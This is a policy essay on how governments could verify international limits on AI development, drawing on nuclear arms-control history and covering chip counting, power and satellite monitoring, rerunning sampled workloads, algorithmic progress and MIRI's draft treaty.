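These cases raise the question of why governments don't simply agree to open everything to inspection. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is keeping its word may also see enough to help defeat it. Their mathematical model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly if

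[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of trying. *G* is the gain from being newly armed rather than punished, and *S* is the total benefit that both sides would lose if the agreement collapsed. If λ is 0.2, *k* is 1, *G* is 30 and *S* is 10, then τ must be at least 0.375.

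That is the minimum transparency the agreement needs. There is also a maximum, because the monitoring side may learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection works, even though both sides would be better off with a deal. In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a side was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

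The model explains why some agreements needed no inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They failed to limit armies and air forces, since civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Checking limits on these forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how low its stocks of war material were.

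In the early 1980s, the United States asked to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time. It then realised it did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same access to its own factories. The INF Treaty succeeded with narrower access, including a sensor at a Soviet factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

Coe and Vaynman also apply the argument to Iraq. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had no weapons to hide, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt.

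They also claim that sufficiently intrusive inspections would have prevented the war, which is harder to accept. They point out that American investigators later searched Iraq thoroughly at modest cost. But those investigators worked under a military occupation, a condition that a sovereign government could hardly accept. Parts of the American government also wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

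The same conflict has come up in AI. Anthropic let METR see secret evidence about its research and then redacted much of it to keep rivals from using it. A foreign government's inspectors would worry Anthropic far more, especially in data centres that also do military or intelligence work. Coe and Vaynman suggest a trusted third party that reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to believe that neither had infiltrated it, which the UN's experience in Iraq gives them reason to doubt.

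### How far the analogy with AI holds

Baker wrote the main study of this analogy, mostly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. Baker is cautiously optimistic, concluding that if governments prepare well, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on very large training runs would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have overcome. Preparing well would be demanding, because governments would need ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, and an early, incomplete inspection system that they could quickly strengthen.

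The comparison works best for chips. Plutonium flows through a plant like Rokkasho as a liquid, and nobody can measure it exactly, so measurement errors could hide a diversion. Advanced chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly. MIRI's *Summary* of one of its technical reports suggests START-like visits to data centres, which MIRI thinks could begin almost immediately. But inspectors can count only the chips that are declared. Secret facilities were the weak point of nuclear safeguards, and hidden chips leave no radioactive particles for inspectors to find.

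Nuclear verification methods suit trained models much less well because, unlike plutonium, a model's weights can be copied by anyone who has them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector can watch a company delete one copy but can't establish that there is no other. Inspectors can therefore check whether anyone is training new models far more reliably than whether anyone has got rid of an old one. A company that deleted a dangerous model together with its training records, as a show of good faith, would repeat Iraq's mistake of destroying evidence along with weapons. South Africa's example suggests keeping the records and letting inspectors study them.

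Permitted and forbidden uses also overlap more in AI than in nuclear technology. Power stations usually need uranium enriched to about 4% or 5%, and bombs typically about 90%, a difference inspectors can measure. But the same AI chip can serve customers in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon. *Dual Use Deception* by Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argues that arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is spread throughout the economy. AI meets both conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* by Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise counts among the core problems the difficulty of telling what chips are doing when their owner wants to deceive. Scher and Thiergart still think verification is probably feasible if governments want it enough to allow physical inspections.

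Limits on training compute also go out of date faster than limits on nuclear material. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly, and the IAEA has used its "significant quantity" thresholds since the 1970s. A compute limit weakens every time someone finds a better algorithm. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP today.

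More chips make the problem worse by shortening the time a country would need to catch up in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries that both keep adding compute. With illustrative numbers, the country that is behind would initially need 12 months to secretly match the leader's frozen capabilities. Two years later, it would need less than six months, even though neither country had broken the agreement.

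Baker anticipates this and recommends giving inspectors flexible powers from the start. The IAEA's powers were slow to expand. A majority of governments could approve new inspection technology, but each country had to ratify wider access for inspectors. Iraq's secret programme came to light in 1991, the Additional Protocol followed in 1997, and many countries still haven't adopted it.

Baker's optimism depends on a weak test, which counts a difficulty as manageable if some nuclear system coped with one as hard. The United States and the Soviet Union revealed where their missiles were, and civilian companies let the IAEA inspect their plants. But an AI agreement might require inspections where private companies, military users and commercial secrets are all in the same building, and no nuclear system has had to manage that combination.

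The record of success is also limited evidence that verification works. Baker reports no known major failure in the strongest verification system for each kind of treaty, but states have rarely tested those systems with serious cheating. Only Iran is known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying an Additional Protocol. Deterrence may explain why there were so few attempts, but some states may not have wanted to cheat, and the count omits any undiscovered violations. For example, the Soviet biological programme appeared much more compliant in 1988 than it did in 1992.

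Baker is more persuasive about what governments can learn to accept. In the IAEA's early years, governments would have considered surprise inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty, but by the end of the 1980s, American monitors were living beside a Soviet missile factory. Verification was also inexpensive. The IAEA's 2022 verification budget was about $150 million, or 0.015% of the roughly $1 trillion a year that companies now invest in AI.

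But that acceptance grew slowly. Nineteen years passed between the first missile limits, which relied on satellites, and START I, which brought inspectors to the long-range missile bases. At the rate AI is now developing, governments that wanted to control its pace would have to reach that acceptance much faster.

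## Checking what AI chips are used for

If governments did accept inspectors quickly, the inspectors would probably begin with chips, which they can count, seal and switch off. To verify a ban on training runs above a certain number of FLOP, Scher and Thiergart would first locate the AI chips, then exclude the sites that could not support a large run, and then check what the remaining sites are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job into confirming that the chips owners declare did the declared work and confirming that nobody has a large stock of undeclared chips. Inspectors need to succeed at both, because a cheat would use whichever chips they understood least.

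### How many chips inspectors can afford to miss

An Nvidia H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP of useful work a second in training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A cheat with 100,000 hidden chips would finish in 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take 289 days, and with 1,000 almost eight years.

Suppose the parties declare ten million chips between them. A counting error of 1% amounts to 100,000 chips, enough for a forbidden run every month. To rule out even one such run a year, inspectors could miss no more than about 7,900 chips, or 0.08% of the total.

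### Finding the chips

The factories are the best place to start, because few companies can make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all of them, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could collect production records from these companies and check them against one another. Each chip needs a known amount of memory, for example, so a false production figure would not match the memory makers' sales. Inspectors would then follow each new chip through testing, packaging and sale to the data centre that installs it.

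This works much less well for chips that companies have already sold. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Another 1.1 million are attributed only to China, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million chips untraced, enough to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the world's chips, although it had looked only for large sites.

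Customs and bank records can fill some of the gaps. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for chip imports that far exceed what a country's declared data centres need. The United States already checks buyers of American weapons before and after shipment under its Blue Lantern programme. Governments could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people whose information led to a $415 million settlement with Merrill Lynch in 2016 later received $83 million between them. Rewards of that size might persuade the builders, electricians and technicians who work on data centres to report what they know.

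Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the device that replied must be within 1,000 km. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem further away but not nearer, so several servers in different places can narrow down its position. The method fails if someone extracts the key, as Scher and Thiergart explain, because they can then have another device answer from the approved location.

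Even a perfect map of chips would not show who uses them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had been using about 2,300 of Nvidia's most advanced chips through a data centre in Indonesia. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia in the same way. A register of chips would therefore need to record customers as well as owners.

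The main tools for finding hidden sites are satellites and electricity data. An article in War on the Rocks describes limits on compute as the most straightforward kind to monitor because data centres and their power sources are visible. This is true of large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100-class chips draws about 10 megawatts and would fit into about 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment it needs looks out of place on a building that small, since only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket.

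How much this matters depends on the agreement's compute limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare treaty proposals with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Limit on a training run | Hidden chips that could reach it in a year | A site of roughly that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | Fits in a 12-metre container |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 793 | Has the same cooling as many ordinary buildings |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,930 | Is close to the smallest that satellites find reliably |
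| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,300 | Is difficult to conceal |

The last column assumes that nobody tries very hard to hide. Wasil and colleagues think infrared images are particularly promising because waste heat is difficult to mask, but they also list ways to disguise a site's heat and power use. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that no one can fully rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though they think a site with 100,000 would be hard to hide. They used only public information, so intelligence agencies may do better.

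### Confirming the count

Inspections start with the owner's declaration, which lists every chip by serial number and position. The owner then stops moving chips while inspectors choose which racks to open. The inspectors compare the serial numbers with the list, look for signs of tampering, put seals on the racks, and install cameras at the exits to show whether any chips leave. MIRI would also have them audit the site's security.

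Inspectors can check a random sample instead of all ten million chips. If 1% of the declared chips were missing or were dummies, a random sample of about 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. If only 0.08% were missing, the sample would have to be about 3,800, which is still manageable. This assumes the inspectors choose the sample freely and can recognise a dummy.

Sampling only reveals whether declared chips are missing. To find undeclared chips, inspectors have to compare the declarations with the factories' records, and old sales records could quite plausibly be off by 1%. Chips break, companies scrap or resell them, and some go missing in transit. Inspectors could ask for the remains of broken chips, but they would have to start before the owners threw them away.

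MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposes that the parties locate and start tracking a very large share of all chips on the day an agreement begins. Inspectors could later conduct challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The first count matters most because a chip it misses may never enter the records.

### Leaving out what cannot matter

Inspectors can't watch every computer, so they would leave out ordinary processors and perhaps small groups of AI chips. Sixteen of the chips in the example would need 495 years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's draft treaty sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that it would also require monitoring of groups of chips equivalent to 16 or more H100s.

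Exempting small sites is safe only if their owners can't combine them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could be used together for a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres if they expect a well-funded state to cheat. The next section covers training split across sites.

### Accounting for the time on declared chips

At the remaining sites, the owner has to show what the chips were used for, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of every job, the inspectors check that it is accurate, and both add up the chip time not accounted for in the register. If that time is too little for a forbidden run, the owner has complied.

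As with hidden chips, a small gap in what inspectors can account for could be enough for a forbidden run. Ten million chips provide 300 million chip-days in a month, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 1% of that. Even if inspectors accounted for 99% of the time on every chip, someone who could pool the remaining time could still complete one forbidden run a month.

Limits on the links between machines are meant to prevent this pooling. When many chips train a model together, they have to exchange corrections to its weights, usually about once a second. One full set of corrections is as large as the model itself, or 2 terabytes for a trillion weights. Chips that serve text to customers send out far less data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and a cap of 10 million bits a second on data entering or leaving it. A group that produces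 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would use about a third of that cap. Sending one full set of corrections would take over 18 days, and a single group working alone would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code. Inspecting the cables proves only that the groups of chips could not easily have worked together. Each group could still be used for smaller runs. Customers who send in video also need a much faster link than those who send text. Developers would also look for training methods that need less communication between groups. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that finding them would take at least a year, unless AI systems were already doing the research very quickly.

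### What sensors outside the chip can show

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including ones for temperature and power draw, to recognise training with no overhead. The classifier was right about 98% of the time overall, but caught only 43% of the hardest disguised cases. A more basic problem is that the owner's software reads the counters, so the owner could report false values.

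A sensor owned by the inspectors avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip trained and ran 17 AI models and did 25 kinds of other work. From five seconds of recording, their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. Attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69%. The best disguise still evaded the classifier fairly often, until Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights.

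A large training run can be detected without a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) worked out what a single power meter on a whole facility could detect. During training, all the chips compute together and then wait while they exchange data, so the facility's power use rises and falls about once a second. That rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, but a method borrowed from sonar can track it. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

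The rhythm can be hidden, but in small-scale training the only disguise that worked required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same result. On 100,000 chips, that would stretch a 29-day run to between 56 and 106 days. The meter still detected at least 87% of disguised runs within a day, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Inspectors watching them all would get between one false alarm every three days and slightly more than one a day, which they could probably handle. But all these results come from simulated power data, and any other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

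It is much harder to tell from electricity how much computing took place. The energy that a calculation uses depends on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. Suppose the declared work fills a fraction *h* of a chip's capacity, and each operation may honestly have cost anything from *r*₁ to *r*₂ in energy. An owner who does the declared work as cheaply as possible can spend the difference on hidden work. If each hidden operation costs *r*₃, the hidden work can take up a fraction

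*h* × (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / *r*₃

of the chip's capacity, as long as the chip has enough free time. With *h* = 0.5, *r*₁ = *r*₃ = 0.8 and *r*₂ = 1.2, that is a quarter. Uncertainty about the energy used for idling and cooling adds to it.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much hidden work power readings could rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, the readings could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. They also constructed a schedule that hid 41%. When inspectors could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9%. Across ten million chips, 5.9% is equivalent to 590,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in five days. Power meters are therefore a good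 way to detect large training runs but a poor way to account for all the work chips do.

A third way to use a sensor is to record what the permitted work looks like and investigate anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with a small model. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, ten million chips would produce about 27 million false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

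Kimpson also found that the monitor depends heavily on the first recording. If the inspectors leave out a kind of permitted work, the monitor usually raises alarms almost constantly, so they will notice the mistake. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors can test the monitor by running a training job of their own, but this doesn't expose every such failure.

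### Rerunning samples of the work

Sensors can suggest that a job was not what the owner declared. To confirm that it was, inspectors can repeat parts of it.

1. During a training run, the company regularly saves the model's weights, along with the code and the data used since the last save.
2. It immediately gives the inspectors a fingerprint of each record, a short number that would change if anyone altered the record later.
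3. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
4. A separate group of chips starts from the saved weights, repeats the training in each chosen interval, and compares the result with the next saved weights.

Suppose the company divides its run into 10,000 intervals and fakes 1% of them to hide other work. If the inspectors rerun about 300 intervals, using 3% of the original compute, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. If only 0.1% are fake, they have to rerun about a quarter of the intervals for the same chance.

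A match proves that the declared calculation happened, but not that it needed as many chips as the company says. If a job should take 60,000 chips for a month and the company reports 100,000, the difference is 1.2 million chip-days, enough for 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore want better models of how efficiently a given data centre could do a given job, and tests for code and data written to deceive this kind of check. Rounding also means that the same calculation on AI chips doesn't always give exactly the same result, so inspectors have to accept small differences, which a cheat may try to exploit.

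The same method can check models in daily use. Inspectors attach *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing between machines, and later repeat a sample of the work to see whether it produces the same data. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes evaluating the evidence from the taps at a site with no outside connection. In principle, inspectors could use this method to show that a group of chips was used only to serve customers.

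The taps have to catch nearly everything. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes an owner who will use any gap that carries little risk of detection. The owner loses if caught even once, which gives inspectors an advantage that defenders of computer systems rarely have. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved questions about building the taps, including whether the light in a fibre is still strong enough after a tap splits it and whether anyone can make enough suitable taps.

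Inspectors could also make the owner fill a chip's memory with random data at intervals and prove it, which would erase unexplained work such as a half-trained model. In an early test by the engineering firm Amodo Design, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Rerunning a company's work requires its weights, code and data, which are its most valuable secrets. No American or Chinese company would send them to a laboratory in the other country. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have inspected, from the building to the chips. It would receive the records, repeat the sampled work, and release only the verdict. The monitored data centres would need simple, single-purpose devices to capture the records.

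Both sides would have to trust the chips inside it, and there is little precedent for that. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia each trusted their own chips, but in decades of arms control talks they never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies had compromised it. MIRI's design tries to avoid this problem by separating the fast chips that repeat the work from much simpler devices that take fingerprints, compare results and control what information leaves. Only the simple devices have to be secure, and experts can examine them far more thoroughly than a modern AI chip.

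An alternative is to build the checking into the AI chips themselves. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But governments would have to rely on suppliers they may not trust, and perhaps replace millions of insecure chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a compromise that puts a secure processor next to an existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years.

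### How soon the methods could work

The four main studies broadly agree on which methods could come first.

| Study | Usable soon | Needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research |
| Wasil and colleagues | Satellites, informants, and customs and financial records | Chips that report their location or use |
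| Baker and colleagues | Informants, staff interviews and intelligence work | Chip features, network taps and outside sensors |
| Harack and colleagues | Agreements to pool AI resources | Rules on what data centres compute, verifiable after about five years of serious effort |

Harack and colleagues sound the most pessimistic because they deliberately make the task hard. They assume that companies can train large models across many small sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that inspectors must check even secret military work without seeing it. Scher and Thiergart expect quicker results because physical inspections can often replace missing technology. The two estimates are compatible because Scher and Thiergart describe a government that lets inspectors in, while Harack and colleagues describe one that insists on keeping its secrets.

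Baker and colleagues do not say when the technical methods will be ready, but they say owners will probably be able to get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The personnel methods are ready sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and punishes informants.

By late 2026, prototypes existed but were very small. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm was building a pilot system that combines network taps with rerunning on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first set-up with two servers of eight H100s each. One of its three tests is whether inspectors can establish where the computing takes place. An independent team decides how to attack the system without showing Lucid its plan,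 and the results will be public even if the system fails. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the set-up has only sixteen chips, while a large data centre has 100,000.

### Whether simple methods are enough

People who doubt that the United States and China could verify a slowdown soon usually argue that the monitoring would have to be confidential, because neither country would let the other's inspectors see its secrets. Confidential monitoring, they say, depends on devices inside the other country's buildings, where a determined state could extract the devices' secret keys or interfere with their circuits. In their view, making the devices secure enough would take years, and until then an agreement would leave the honest side exposed to cheating.

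AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) rejects the first step. It proposes that each country let the other's inspectors into its AI companies, with access to the buildings, staff, messages, code and records of what the chips are doing. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence exists. Inspectors could look at the jobs that use the most compute and ask what they are for. Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and electricity data would guard against hidden projects. The paper argues that the companies would lose few secrets, because rival states can already steal them.

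The proposal would probably work well against an ordinary AI company that wanted to run a forbidden job on its own chips. Hundreds of people may know about such a job, and it would be hard to keep out of every message and log. The proposal would also let inspectors check compliance with research rules that no sensor could test.

It is less convincing about secrecy. AI Frontiers points out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads, but the hosts kept those warheads covered. Full access to an AI company would be like inspecting the warheads uncovered. Spies may be able to steal some of what a company knows, but full access would reveal all of it, legally and at once.

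Governments that reject both full access and immature devices could still switch chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback wherever other checks leave doubt. Inspectors cut the power to part of a data centre, seal the connection, and watch a meter that should read almost zero. This reveals nothing about the owner's work and requires no new technology. As a last resort, the parties could shut down whole sites. That would be enormously expensive because the same chips serve customers, and a government that depended on them for medicine or defence might refuse. Confidential monitoring would let most of the chips keep running, so it is worth developing even if training can be stopped without it.

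Neither approach deals with chips that the inspectors don't know about. MIRI argues that supplier audits, satellites, inspections and informants together would make large projects hard to hide. That seems right for a site of 100,000 chips but doubtful for one of 10,000, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under ten months. The more declared chips the parties switched off, the greater the advantage a hidden site would give its owner.

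## Progress that chip counts would miss

Even if inspectors found every chip and stopped every large training run, AI models could still improve. Capability depends on more than compute, and developers who can't get more compute will work harder on the other factors.

### Getting more from the same compute

The best-known way to make progress without more chips is to find better algorithms or prepare better data. Developers can also continue training a model they already have. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI used a smaller model and scaled up the later stages of training. GPT-5 still scores more than 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index. A limit on training FLOP set between the two models' totals would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is stronger.

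Some improvements need no training. A model often does better if it spends more computation on each answer, as GPT-5.5 Pro does. Better software around the model can also help, for example by giving it tools or dividing a job among several copies. An inspector who counts only training FLOP would miss these gains.

Finally, a developer can break the limit without a large data centre by splitting a run across many small sites.

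### How fast the compute requirement falls

To measure progress in algorithms and data, researchers often pick a level of capability and track how quickly the smallest training run that reaches it shrinks. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so many of these trends rest on a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could take a fivefold saving in one month, assume it repeats every month, and get an improvement of 5¹² times a year.

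More careful estimates still differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of this yearly factor, all between roughly 3 and 4. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, after allowing for the later stages of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16 from the median of its trend lines and 60 from a weighted average.

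Some estimates are high partly because of distillation, in which followers train on the output of stronger models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Existing models could still be used as teachers during a freeze, so the high estimates may be the right ones for judging how soon a small secret project could match today's best models. They probably overstate how fast the project could surpass those models, because it would have no better model to learn from.

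A limit that is meant to hold capability still has to fall as fast as the compute requirement. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a limit that starts at *C* must after *t* years be

*C* / *r*ᵗ.

With *r* = 3, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP has to drop to 10²⁶ / 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years. It has to drop to 10²⁴ FLOP with Epoch AI's best guess of 10, and to 2.8 × 10²² FLOP with MIRI's figure of 60.

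A freeze might itself slow this decline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of more than 20,000. On this account, much of the measured progress came from using a few good methods at increasing scale, and those gains would stop growing if training runs stopped getting larger.

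That would make a compute limit more effective, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the largest figure is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Companies could keep improving their data during a freeze.

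### The smallest run that inspectors could stop

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size of training run enforcement fails. They divide enforcement into three jobs: ensuring that monitored chips obey the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that owners have hidden. Lowering the limit on training runs makes the first two jobs more expensive, but inspectors can still watch each known chip and switch it off if in doubt. Hidden chips are harder to find because a small enough site looks like any other building.

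The forum summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable*, concludes that if nobody tries to hide, a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s. The figure is rough because it rests on a single study, and a state that tried to conceal its sites might hide larger ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Only four set a limit on training: *Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

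| Proposal | Bans runs above | Hidden H100s that could reach this in a year | Kinds of method for finding hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 6 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 793 | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,300 | 3 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,300 | None |

Only the two limits of 10²⁷ FLOP are above the breaking point, and better algorithms would soon bring them below it. The number of chips needed has to fall by a factor of 7.93 to reach 10,000. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, this takes log 7.93 / log *r* years. That is three years if the requirement halves annually and just under two if it falls to a third. It is eleven months at Epoch AI's best guess for the rate and six months at MIRI's high estimate.

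### Training spread over many small sites

MIRI's draft requires owners to register any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. In April 2026, MIRI described a loophole in which someone places thousands of smaller groups in different buildings and trains one model on all of them over the internet. The draft already banned this, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

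MIRI simulated such networks and then added a second test, which also requires registration of any group of chips with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the total for 16 H100s. This lowers the limit for older chips such as Nvidia's A100, which can have as much memory as an H100 but has about a third of the speed. An unregistered group could have about 50 A100s under the old rule but can have only 16 under the new one. MIRI estimates that the change makes secretly training a frontier-scale model cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many sites.

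A frontier-scale run would then need tens of thousands of sites, and MIRI argues that at least one of the technicians who visited them would report it. This argument is convincing for the largest runs, but much less so for runs near the draft's limit. 79 H100s, or five groups of 16, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. Even if slow connections wasted three quarters of the computing, 20 groups would be enough, and a few loyal people could maintain them.

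Barnett (2026) suggests in *The Closing Window* that internet providers could look for the traffic such a network produces, though a competent evader might disguise it. Governments could also require registration of smaller groups, but they would then have to inspect many more owners.

### The MIRI draft's answer

The draft deals with better algorithms partly through its training rules. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. A team that secretly invented a better method could not use it in a monitored run without showing it to the inspectors.

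The head of the treaty's technical body may also lower the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but after 30 days the change needs the approval of an Executive Council on which every member has a veto. The United States and China would be the first members, so either could stop the limits from keeping pace with better algorithms.

The rules are weakest for small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Their owner would not have to register them and could use them to exceed the limit on further training within six months.

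Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, conclude that governments have to restrict research as well. If algorithms improve threefold a year, then in two and a half years the smallest group of chips that inspectors must monitor shrinks from 16 to a single chip. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need far less compute from the start.

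The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training across scattered sites or evading the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

It permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, if the work doesn't advance general capability. Governments would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and station auditors in high-risk organisations.

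If there is credible evidence of a violation, inspectors can demand access to a site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Unless the suspected country loses its vote, the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory.

### Watching research instead of chips

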